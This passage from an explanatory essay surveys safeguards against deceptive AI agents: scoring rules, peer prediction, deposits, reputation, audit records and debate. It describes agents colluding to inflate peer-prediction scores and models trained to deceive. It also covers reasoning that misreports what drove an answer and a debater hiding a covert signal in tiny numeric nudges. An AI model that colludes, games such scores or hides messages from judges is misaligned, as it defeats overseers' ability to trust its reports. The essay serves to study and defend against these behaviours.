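Checking every claim is expensive, so it would help if agents gained by telling the truth. When an outcome eventually becomes known, a scoring rule can arrange this. Suppose Bob must forecast whether a delivery will be late, and pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between his stated probability $r$ and the outcome (1 if late, 0 if not). If he really believes the probability is $p$, his expected penalty is

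$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

He can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $r = p$. If he believes 0.7, he expects to lose 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.25 by saying 0.9.

Exaggerating adds little to the expected penalty, and a lie may gain more than that. If the penalty is in units of £100, Bob loses an average of £4 by saying 0.9 when he believes 0.7. If the exaggeration would win him £10 elsewhere, the unit would have to exceed £250 to keep him honest. Calibration helps a listener interpret an honest forecaster's reports, but a dishonest forecaster has a reason to change only if the penalty for lying is larger than the gain.

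#### When nobody will learn the answer

Many questions have no outcome to score. Peer prediction instead pays an agent according to how well its answer helps someone predict another agent's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One agent is the source, with answer $A_s$, and another is the target, with answer $A_t$. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

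$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

Suppose half of all lanes are wide enough for the van, and two agents each judge a lane correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. If one thinks the lane is wide enough, the other, if honest, will say so with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, up from 0.5. The agents can be scored by comparing their reports, without anyone measuring the lane. An honest "wide enough" scores $\log_2(0.68/0.5) = 0.44$ if the other agrees and $\log_2(0.32/0.5) = -0.64$ if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.10. An agent that says the opposite of what it thinks averages about −0.30.

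This method is vulnerable to collusion. Two agents could ignore the lane and both say "wide enough" whenever the order number is even. Their answers would always match, so an expert that had learned their pattern could predict one perfectly from the other. Each agent would score 1 every time, about ten times the reward for honesty. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, but their proof assumes that each agent's answer depends only on its private judgement, which excludes the order number. They acknowledge that their theorems cover lone deceivers and that collusion needs further research.

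Copies of one model could raise their scores without conspiring. If they all tend to say "wide enough" whenever the description of a lane is long, that tendency makes their answers predict each other. Peer prediction rewards whatever the agents have in common, so it requires that the truth be the only influence they share.

The main proof also requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues relax this requirement for large and varied groups, but the numbers required are high. Suppose $I_0$, which limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, and $L_0$, which limits how far the agents' starting beliefs differ, add up to 1. With two possible answers, the theorem then requires 626 participants and 626 experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem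 gives only a sufficient condition.

The experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy, without an answer key, by training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which came from a model with only 135 million parameters. In a separate comparison, ordinary model judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

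This is the best evidence that a weak observer can reward honesty in stronger models. But the deceptive models in these comparisons had been told to deceive and had not learned how to raise their scores. A harder test would train several models together against the score and give them something to gain from coordinating their lies.

### Commitments that bind

Even if an agent reports honestly about a lane, its van may not turn up unless the agent loses something by breaking its promise. In Madmoun and Lahlou's prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player at most 2 points. If each player first hands over a 3-point deposit, which it loses by defecting, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does, so a promise to cooperate is believable.

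A deposit works only if someone holds it and can tell who defected. If the holder detects half of all defections, the deposit must exceed 4 points. The promise must also be specific enough to check. No program could have enforced a promise to "keep the partner's plans in mind", but a contract that paid only after a program found the promised code would have immediately exposed the false report in Khatua and colleagues' coding experiments.

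Letting players punish each other is a poor substitute for having a neutral party hold deposits, as the losses in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game showed. Adding only a deposit to that game, or to O'Neill and colleagues' board game, would show whether language models respond to binding commitments as the theory predicts.

#### Reputation and identity

Reputation can replace a deposit if the parties expect to meet again. Suppose there is a probability $\delta$ of another deal after each one, and a player that has been cheated never cooperates with that partner again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, without a deposit, cooperating throughout earns 3 points per deal, while cheating earns 5 once and then 1 per deal. Cooperation is at least as good if

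$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So the agents need at least an even chance of dealing with each other again, or a shared record that later partners will consult.

A record of past behaviour is no use if a cheat can return under a new name. Easily created names also undermine the limit on the number of liars, because one operator could enter a group as ten agents and hold ten votes, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to tie each agent to a company or person that can be held responsible, and to have the agent sign its messages.

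Verified identity shows who is speaking but not whether the speaker is honest. For AI systems, it may not even show that the same agent is speaking, because a developer can replace the model behind a name. The new model then inherits a reputation it didn't earn. A useful identity would therefore include the model's version and instructions, and its reputation would have to be at least partly reset when either changed.

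Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a record that could support all of this. An agent must write down the claim, the evidence for it, the tests it faced and the verdict before storing a memory or approving a plan. Later entries can correct earlier ones but not erase them. In their illustrative example, a flood rescue system confidently predicts that a route will work, although by its own measures the prediction has little support. The record blocks the plan until a drone has checked the route. Chang and Chang leave the experiment to future work. If the record worked, it would be easier to establish what an agent promised and on what grounds.

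### What a transcript cannot show about intent

Even a complete and unaltered record doesn't show why an agent said what it did. If the warehouse's agent reports a driver who doesn't exist, it may be lying, it may have misread a list, or someone may have given it a false list. The record would contain the same words in each case. A contract can penalise the false report whatever its cause, but anyone deciding whether to trust the agent again needs to know the cause.

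Reading an agent's stated reasoning is of limited help in detecting deception. Chang and Chang cite studies in which models' explanations misreported what influenced their answers. In other studies they cite, models gave the same answer even after researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning that supposedly led to it. An agent that describes a plan to deceive in its reasoning probably has one, but the lack of such a description is only weak evidence that the agent is honest.

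A transcript can also contain only accurate statements and still serve a hidden purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show this mathematically for a form of debate in which one side states a probability at each step and the other may challenge it. The judge tolerates small errors because even honest estimates are never exact. A debater can therefore nudge each number up or down to signal something unrelated to the question and still win with the correct answer.

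The courier's agent could do the same with journey times. Suppose it rounds every estimate up by half a minute when a rival's warehouse is short of staff, and down when it isn't. No single estimate would look wrong, but anyone who knew the code could average a few hundred of them and learn whether the rival was short of staff. In Holland and colleagues' model, the information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the nudge's size, so a nudge half as large takes about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. They suggest checking for small errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This narrows the channel they studied but would not catch a signal carried by, for instance, the order of an agent's arguments.

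Evidence about intent has to come from outside the conversation. Researchers can put an agent in situations where lying would benefit it and test whether it lies, or they can look inside the model. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This is feasible for two copies of one model, but rival companies are unlikely to give each other this access, and a model with a different architecture would first have to learn what the other's activations mean.

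### Which safeguard addresses which threat

None of these safeguards covers every way a partner can deceive, and some conflict with each other. For example, debate needs agents with opposed interests, while a deposit works by aligning their interests.

| Threat | Safeguard | Main assumption | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few liars split a group that must agree on a number | Discard the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest values | More than two-thirds of the agents are honest | Proof, and small tests by Anand and Pappas against crude liars |
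| False answers in text | Each reader scores the answers and drops the worst | Readers can recognise a wrong answer | Tests by Lee and colleagues with seven or nine agents and one kind of liar |
| One flaw turns several agents at once | Use at least four developers, with equal numbers of agents | Different developers' models fail separately | Arithmetic only, and shared errors between families cast doubt on the assumption |
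| A false claim too long for the listener to check | Debate before a judge | The debaters are opponents, and nobody can forge the final piece of evidence | Proof for ideal debaters, and a test on images of digits by Irving and colleagues |
| An argument whose flaw nobody can locate | Prover-estimator debate | The honest argument is stable and splits into few parts | Corrected proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
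| A dishonest forecast | Scoring rule | The outcome becomes known, and the stake exceeds the gain from lying | Proof |
| A dishonest answer that nobody can verify | Peer prediction | The agents do not collude or share irrelevant habits | Proof for lone liars, and tests by Qiu and colleagues on models told to deceive |
| A broken promise | Contract or deposit | Someone neutral can detect the breach and collect the penalty | Game theory, while the promise games with language models left promises unenforced |
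| A cheat that returns under a new name, or under many | Verified identity and a shared record | The model behind the name stays the same | Game theory and a proposed record format by Chang and Chang |
| Accurate statements that serve a hidden purpose | Look for small errors that persist across rounds | The checker knows what kind of pattern to look for | Mathematical model by Holland and colleagues |
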